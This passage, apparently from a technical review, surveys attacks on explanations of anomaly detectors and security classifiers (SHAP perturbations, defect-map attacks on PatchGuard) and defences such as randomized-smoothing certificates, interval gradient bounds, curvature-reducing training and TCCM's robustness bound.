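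The audit's main concern is that explainers evaluate the model on impossible inputs. For example, the path that integrated gradients uses between a UDP flow and a TCP flow includes flows that are partly both. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if an explainer queries models only at valid inputs, it gives the same explanation for any two models that return the same information there. For gradient methods, the models must have the same gradients as well as the same scores at those inputs. If valid inputs always have $v=0$, the functions $f(u,v)=0$ and $g(u,v)=v$ have the same values on all of them but different gradients, (0, 0) and (0, 1).

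Restricting the explainer to valid traffic would help less with anomaly detectors. Valid traffic includes many anomalies, and two autoencoders that agree on normal traffic can still disagree about a valid anomaly. They could then give different explanations for it.

### Small random changes that keep the verdict

An attack on an alarm's explanation must leave the verdict unchanged, and *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) imposes a similar condition. Its stability test covers three of the study's four supervised classifiers of traffic from connected devices: a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small trees. The explanations come from a version of SHAP designed for trees.

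Tolay took 100 observations, half of them attacks, and made small random changes to nine continuous features out of 39. The basic scale of the changes was 1% of each feature's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. Tolay kept a change only if the predicted class stayed the same and the model's confidence moved by no more than 0.05. The test measures how the changes affect the explanation, but they are random and do not target it.

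| Model | Top-5 Jaccard, scale 0.5% | Scale 1% | Scale 2% | Cosine similarity, scale 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.913 | 0.866 | 0.822 | 0.954 |
| Random forest | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.859 | 0.971 |
| XGBoost | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.749 | 0.955 |

Tiny random changes often replaced a listed feature but left most of each list the same. For XGBoost, the 95% confidence interval for similarity at the 1% scale was 0.763 to 0.804, whereas two random lists of five from 39 features would have an average similarity of about 0.08. A search for the worst change could only lower the similarity found with random changes.

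Halving the perturbation scale from 1% to 0.5% reduced the loss of similarity for XGBoost only from 0.217 to 0.182. The loss would have roughly halved if the attribution were smooth and its list changed only at occasional near-ties. Trees split the data at fixed thresholds, and an attribution can jump when a feature crosses one, so many of the observations may lie very close to a threshold. Kitsune's autoencoders are smooth and have no such thresholds, which is one reason not to apply Tolay's figures to them.

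Explanations of attacks were in some respects less stable than those of benign traffic. For the random forest, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.852 for attacks and 0.919 for benign observations. The overall average can therefore overstate the stability of the explanations an analyst reads after an alarm.

The changes are small but may not be feasible. The nine features include the minimum, average, maximum and total of related quantities. Tolay keeps each feature within its usual range but does not describe recomputing any of them from the others, so many of the perturbed observations probably contain contradictions like those Zaro found.

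### Attacks aimed at explanations of security classifiers

*Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) tested six published attacks that target explanations while preserving predictions. The tests used supervised classifiers for phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent online shops. Only two of the attacks alter the input being explained, and both mostly failed.

One of these is a genetic search, which repeatedly makes random changes to an input and keeps those that bring its SHAP explanation closer to a chosen target. The rank correlation between the original and altered explanations, where 1 means no change, was 0.92 in an example from the malware data and between 0.95 and 1 in the other cases. Mia and Pritom report that mainly low-ranked features moved and that some altered values were far outside the original distribution.

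A rank correlation is a poor measure of what an analyst sees. The malware classifier has 29 features, and if the top one fell to 18th place while the others kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.92. Mia and Pritom's description shows that no change this large happened in their example, but we could not tell that from the correlation alone.

The other input attack is the black-box method of Kuppa and Le-Khac. Mia and Pritom ran it against gradient-based explanations of a neural network, with 50 inputs from each dataset. They counted a trial as successful if the prediction stayed the same and the explanation came very close to the target. The attack succeeded on four of the 50 inputs (8%) for the fraudulent shops and on none for the other three datasets. In the successful example they show, the attack gave the length of a domain name a fractional value, which no real domain can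 have.

Kuppa and Le-Khac reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on another malware dataset. They published no code, so Mia and Pritom wrote their own version, and the difference in results could come from the implementation. Mia and Pritom also removed strongly correlated features before training, which left between 8 and 29 per dataset. This could make explanations more stable, because attribution can't shift between near-duplicate features once the duplicates are removed. Anomaly detectors like Kitsune, however, keep their correlated features and depend on them.

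The genetic search also ran for only 20 iterations on the deep models. These failures are therefore weak evidence of robustness, and even weaker evidence about unsupervised detectors. They do show that an attack can do well in its original paper but fail on new data.

The four other attacks alter the model or the data that the explainer uses, and they worked much better. One changes only which background examples SHAP compares an input with. On the intrusion data, this reversed the sign of a login feature's importance. Background examples play much the same role as the normal reference in an anomaly explanation. An intruder who is already sending traffic while a detector collects its normal data might therefore be able to influence later explanations without changing the flagged input.

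### Maps that locate defects

Many systems that inspect products or medical scans produce an anomaly map, which gives each pixel an anomaly score. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) attacked the maps of ten earlier methods and of their own more robust method, also called PatchGuard. None of these methods learns from labelled real defects, although some train on artificial ones. These tests are therefore closer to unsupervised detection than the tests on traffic classifiers.

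An anomaly map resembles an attribution because both assign a number to each part of the input and draw attention to the largest. But the detector produces the map directly, without a separate explainer that works from a finished score. A map of reconstruction errors shows the error at each pixel, which gives the same ranking as a saliency map if the autoencoder is linear and at its best fit. In a deep detector, the rankings can differ, and the saliency map can change while the anomaly map stays the same.

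The attack takes up to 1,000 gradient steps and changes each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. Each step is meant to raise the scores of normal pixels and lower those of defective ones, so the attack targets the map directly and the attacker needs to know where the defect is.

Nafez and colleagues measure the maps by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect map scores 100% and a random one 50%. Averaged over eight datasets, the ten earlier methods scored between 91.0% and 97.7% before the attack and between 3.9% and 13.6% after it. Their attacked maps were worse than random, usually ranking normal pixels above defective ones. PatchGuard's average fell from 94.8% to 81.1%.

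An inspector using a defect map with an AUROC of 81.1% can still look in the wrong place, because AUROC does not show which pixels score highest. If 1,000 of an image's 50,000 pixels are defective, each defective pixel would have, on average, about 9,300 normal pixels ranked above it, compared with about 2,500 before the attack. The 1,000 highest-scoring pixels might therefore include few defective ones.

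It also does not show whether the system still flags the attacked image. PatchGuard's score for a whole image is the average of its highest patch scores. If the attack raises the scores of normal areas enough, the system may still flag the image while the map points away from the defect. Otherwise, the defective image may pass inspection, which would make this an evasion attack. Nafez and colleagues report the results for image scores separately and only as averages, so it is unclear how often the system still flagged an image whose map had been attacked.

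PatchGuard trains on artificial defects, which it makes by distorting part of a normal image's foreground. The location of each distortion is known, so the network can be trained on attacked images to keep the map correct. An added loss term encourages the network to spread its attention over more of the image. On the VisA dataset of industrial products, the AUROC under attack was 85.2% with this term and 72.1% without it. Nafez and colleagues also trained six earlier methods on attacked images, but none exceeded 21.7% on VisA.

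One could make artificial traffic anomalies in a similar way, by altering known features of normal flows, but it would be harder to make them realistic. Almost any small change to an image's pixel values gives another valid image, so the ℓ∞ bound accurately describes what someone could do by editing the image file, though not what they could do by scratching the product or changing the lighting. With traffic, even someone who can edit the stored feature values must keep totals, averages and rates consistent to avoid obvious contradictions.

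## Defences and guarantees

Training on attacked images made PatchGuard's defect maps more robust, but Nafez and colleagues could only show this for the attacks they tried. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the norm bound, however it is found, can change an explanation by more than a stated amount. Researchers have obtained certificates by averaging explanations over random noise and by computing bounds on the gradient. Other methods train networks to have more stable explanations but don't prove anything about a particular input. Most of this work concerns classifiers.

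### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad (2017) averages the saliency maps of many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), Levine, Singla and Feizi derived a certificate for a modified version of SmoothGrad by extending a result about class labels from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

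Let $h_i(x)$ be the attribution of feature $i$, scaled between 0 and 1, and let $\bar h_i(x)$ be its average over copies of $x$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every feature. An attacker who moves the input by a Euclidean distance $\rho$ also shifts the distribution of noisy copies by $\rho$. If $\rho$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the original and shifted distributions mostly overlap, so $\bar h_i$ cannot change much.

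The worst case is simple. For a given original average, the new average falls furthest if $h_i$ is 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move and 0 on the other. Only the noise along the direction of the move then matters, and it follows a one-dimensional normal distribution. If $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, then

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x))-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\Big)\le\bar h_i(x+\delta)\le\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x))+\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\Big)$$

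The attacker may lower one feature while raising another, so feature $i$ is certain to stay ahead of feature $j$ as long as

$$\rho\le\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x))-\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_j(x))\Big]$$

The proof uses nothing about $h$ except its range, so the explainer can contain jumps, loops or selections.

When Levine and colleagues applied the certificate to ordinary saliency maps, it guaranteed almost nothing. Their modified method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, therefore sets the largest entries of each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A feature's average is then the share of noisy copies in which its entry is among the largest.

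The guarantee depends on this selection because it spreads the averages apart. Two features with averages of 0.30 and 0.20 keep their order up to a budget of only 0.16σ. If instead one feature is selected in 95% of the copies and the other in 5%, they keep their order up to 1.64σ.

Levine and colleagues certify a whole list by comparing the feature in place $i$ with the one in place $2K-i$. If the pair passes the test, at least $i$ of the K features stay on the list. For K = 5, comparing the fourth feature with the sixth can certify that at least four stay. The printed condition cannot certify all five, since it would compare the fifth feature with itself. However, the proof also works with place $2K-i+1$, so comparing the fifth feature with the sixth can certify all five.

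A computer can only estimate the averages, so the certificate needs a margin for sampling error. With $q$ noisy copies, $n$ features and confidence $p$, the margin is

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

Levine and colleagues allow for sampling error by subtracting a margin from the higher average and adding it to the lower one. For an ImageNet photograph at 95% confidence, the 50 noisy copies usual for SmoothGrad give a margin of 0.395, which is too large for a useful certificate. They used 8,192 copies, which lowers the margin to 0.031. With Kitsune's 115 features, the same number of copies would give a margin of 0.023.

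The sparsified version produced useful certificates for ImageNet, but for a tiny ℓ2 budget of 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the photograph, a change of that size alters each pixel value by about a fiftieth of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can store. Attacks on photographs can reach an ℓ2 length of about 12 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Levine and colleagues also attacked a slightly relaxed version on CIFAR-10. It resisted the attacks much better than SmoothGrad, but only about as well as a version that averages squared gradients and has almost no certified robustness. The attacks used perturbations computed on a separately trained network, so a more direct attack might have been more effective.

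### What smoothing would do for an anomaly detector

Levine and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and published certificates for explanations of anomaly detectors are hard to find. An original calculation with the four temperature sensors illustrates what to expect from one. The saliency map lists sensors 1 and 4, and the smallest ℓ2 budget that replaces sensor 4 with sensor 3 is 0.035. With noise of scale 0.02, sensor 4 is on the list for 96% of the noisy copies and sensor 3 for 4%. The certificate is then 0.02 × 1.77, which is also 0.035.

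The certificate cannot be improved, but the smoothed explanation is no harder to attack than the original. By symmetry, sensors 3 and 4 appear equally often exactly when their attributions are equal. Smoothing helps more when the gradient jumps back and forth over distances shorter than the noise, because averaging evens out those jumps.

Certifying Kitsune's explanations against the ℓ2 budget of 0.2 in the DeepAID test would require noise with $\sigma$ of about 0.14, even if the relevant features made the list in 95% and 5% of 8,192 noisy copies. That is seven times the scale at which the random start removed most of the attack's effect. In a linear autoencoder with 115 features and a 10-dimensional bottleneck, this noise adds about 2 to the average anomaly score, as much as two features each wrong by their full range. The explanation of a mild anomaly would then mostly reflect the noise.

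DeepAID's random start does not provide this kind of guarantee, because DeepAID runs one search and returns one list, so there is no average for the proof to bound. Averaging over many random starts would not be enough either, because the reset would still restore the attacker's values in every search.

To smooth DeepAID properly, one would add noise to the anomaly, run the complete search on each noisy copy and count how often each feature is selected. Levine and colleagues' proof would cover the result, even though the selection step is discontinuous. With 8,192 copies and 20 iterations each, one explanation would take about 164,000 iterations. This may be acceptable for occasional alerts, but not for large numbers of them.

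*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies each feature separately. It labels a pixel important or unimportant if more than a share $\tau$ of the noisy copies agree, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. The label holds for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. An analyst could use a similar method to learn which listed features are certain and which are doubtful, which is more useful than knowing that four out of five will stay but not which ones.

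A third certificate, from *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), uses uniform noise and guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the explanations before and after an attack. It is less helpful for lists, because cosine similarity barely fell when the list changed in the sensor example.

### Interval bounds on the gradient

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) bounds the gradient without sampling. The method gives each feature an interval from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$, which is an ℓ∞ budget, and computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer. It then works backwards through the network, using intervals for the weights' products and the slopes of the activation functions, to get a range for every entry of the gradient.

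The interval method computes ranges that always contain the true gradient, whereas Wang and Kong's bounds assume that the attribution is approximately linear near the input. The interval method needs only about as much compute as four forward passes, but it treats numbers as independent when they depend on each other.

In an original calculation for the sensors, the method finds that the average reading can move by ε, so each residual can apparently move by 2ε. Combining four such residuals gives a range of ±6ε for each entry of the gradient, twice the true range of ±3ε.

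| Method | ℓ∞ budget up to which the list is certain |
|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer intervals | 0.008 |
| Exact range of each gradient entry | 0.017 |
| Exact range of the gap between entries | 0.025 |

Even exact ranges for the entries are not enough, because they allow sensor 3's entry to be at its maximum size while sensor 4's is at its minimum, which no single perturbation can cause.

The error accumulates with depth, so Wicker and colleagues could not certify large networks such as VGG16, a standard image classifier. Their method also excludes pooling and batch normalisation, which are common in image networks. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers of up to 256 neurons, and convolutional networks with over half a million parameters. Kitsune's small autoencoders would fit within these limits, but the method would need to be extended to handle a score that compares the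 output with the input.

The intervals for ordinary networks were too wide to certify much, so Wicker and colleagues added their total width to the training loss. On two financial datasets, they tested whether an attacker could push a person's gender into the top five features. Only networks trained with this penalty received certificates, and their accuracy did not drop.

The penalty reduced accuracy more on images. Each increase of 0.01 in the training budget reduced accuracy on MNIST digits by about 2%. On three datasets of small medical images, training with a budget of 0.01 and testing with 0.025 reduced accuracy by 3% to 20%. On the dataset where accuracy fell most, the share of certified test images rose from 0% to 73%.

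Part of this stability comes from making the explanations less specific to the input. At its extreme, the penalty produces a linear classifier, which has the same saliency map for every image. Shrinking all the gradient's entries by the same factor also reduces the total width, but doesn't change their ranking.

Wicker and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their penalty would conflict with anomaly detection in an autoencoder. In a linear autoencoder, the range of each gradient entry depends only on how strongly the reconstruction error reacts to the input. The penalty could therefore reach zero only if the network copied every input perfectly, and such a network would detect no anomalies.

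### Training for lower curvature

Since curvature makes explanations fragile, researchers have tried to reduce it during training. In 1992, Drucker and Le Cun published a forerunner of these methods, which penalised the length of the gradient to help networks generalise. Dombrowski and colleagues later penalised the Hessian instead, as Chen and colleagues did in R2ET. These penalties alone do not certify that an explanation is robust.

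Adversarial training that protects only predictions may not protect explanations. Levine and colleagues attacked the saliency maps of MNIST classifiers and compared the most salient quarter of the pixels before and after the attack. The overlap was 58.5% for an adversarially trained network and 57.3% for an ordinary one. When they instead trained a network on attacks against its saliency maps, the overlap exceeded 80%.

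Penalising curvature during training is slow because it requires extra derivatives. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, report that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can achieve much the same effect with a large enough learning rate.

If the training loss has curvature $h$ along some direction in weight space, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta h$. When $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and training leaves the minimum. A large learning rate therefore favours solutions where the loss curves only gently as the weights change.

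Mehrpanah and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, lower curvature in the weights implies lower curvature in the inputs. Intuitively, a small change to the first layer's weights affects the network much as a small change to its input does. The proof assumes that training is close to convergence and that the loss is smooth, although ReLU networks have kinks. It also assumes that a measure of the network's internal signals does not fall as the learning rate rises, which they checked only on a small network.

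They trained a ResNet50 and a ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier, on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They then searched for the perturbation that turned the gradient furthest. Their sensitivity measure is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle the gradient turns, minus a penalty for changing the network's output.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
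|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |

Training with the explicit penalty took about four times as long as training with the large learning rate. A network whose activation was replaced with a smooth one after training had a sensitivity of 0.00, but its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for Imagenette's ten classes.

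The gain for ResNet50 is impressive, but it requires running stochastic gradient descent close to the learning rate at which training would diverge. The other methods used the moderate rate because several of them failed at higher ones, so that choice may explain part of the contrast.

A low sensitivity also doesn't guarantee a stable list. If the output penalty is zero, a sensitivity of 0.10 corresponds to a turn of about 5.7 degrees, and a smaller turn changed half the list in the sensor example.

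The benefit often disappears for explanations based on softmax attention. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer, and some explainers present them as attributions. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. An attacker can hardly change weights that have to stay nearly equal, but if nearly all the weight can fall on one part of the input, the attacker may be able to shift it to another.

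Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that attention weights can change more when their minimum entropy is lower. Entropy is high when the weights are evenly spread. Large learning rates tend to increase the size of the matrices that produce the attention, which lowers the minimum entropy. Training with large learning rates can therefore make attention explanations less stable even as it makes gradient explanations more stable.

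Replacing softmax with attention whose weights need not sum to 1 restored the benefit in the experiments. However, the result depended heavily on the activation function, and the change makes existing pretrained weights unusable. The main experiments also trained every network from scratch.

Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test anomaly detectors. A large learning rate could not help a linear autoencoder at its best fit, because the largest eigenvalue of its score's Hessian is 2 at any learning rate. In a deep autoencoder, a large learning rate might reduce the curvature beyond this, but mainly near normal data.

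### An anomaly detector with a robustness proof

In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) present Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching (TCCM), a detector for tabular data that addresses both explanation and robustness. TCCM borrows from flow matching, a technique for generating data in which a network learns to move points from one distribution to another.

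TCCM learns to move normal data to the origin. Its network $f$ receives an input $x$ and a time between 0 and 1, and learns to output $-x$ whatever the time. For normal data, $f(x)+x$ is therefore close to zero. At a fixed time, which is 1 by default, the anomaly score and the attribution of feature $i$ are

$$S(x)=\|f(x)+x\|_2,\qquad A_i(x)=|f_i(x)+x_i|$$

Since $-f(x)$ acts as a copy of the input, the score has the same form as a reconstruction error, and each feature's attribution is its own error. Across 47 datasets, TCCM had the best average rank among 45 detectors.

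The robustness result assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. The proposition then states that

$$|S(x+\delta)-S(x)|\le(L+1)\|\delta\|_2$$

If the score is at least $(L+1)\varepsilon$ above the threshold, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm at most ε can stop the alarm. This guarantee prevents evasion but does not protect the attribution, which an attack can change while the score hardly moves, as in the example with six sensors.

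The proof does contain a bound on the attribution, although the proposition doesn't mention it. Its first step shows that the residual vector $f(x)+x$ moves by at most $(L+1)\|\delta\|_2$. The attributions are the absolute values of this vector's entries, so they cannot move further than the vector does. The gap between two attributions therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,(L+1)\|\delta\|_2$. This last step is an original addition, and it guarantees that features $i$ and $j$ keep their order if

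$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{A_i(x)-A_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,(L+1)}$$

This guarantee is useful only if $L$ is known and small, but the main text gives no value for it. Every ReLU network has a finite $L$, though it can be very large. Li and colleagues suggest limiting it with spectral normalisation, which restricts how much each layer can stretch its input.

Even the smallest realistic $L$ gives a loose bound. To output $-x$ for varied normal data, $f$ must change about as much as its input, so $L$ is at least about 1. If TCCM copied the four sensors as the linear autoencoder does, $L$ would be exactly 1, and the formula would guarantee that the list stays the same for perturbations up to 0.018. The list actually stays the same up to 0.035. The bound is loose because the proof adds the size of the change in $f(x)$ to that of the change in $x$, although the two changes largely cancel for a good detector.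 Bounding the residual directly would avoid this loss.

The argument behind TCCM's guarantee also applies to any autoencoder explained by its own reconstruction errors. These errors are easier to certify than the gradient because they change continuously even in a ReLU network. A stable list of the largest errors can still omit the feature that caused them.
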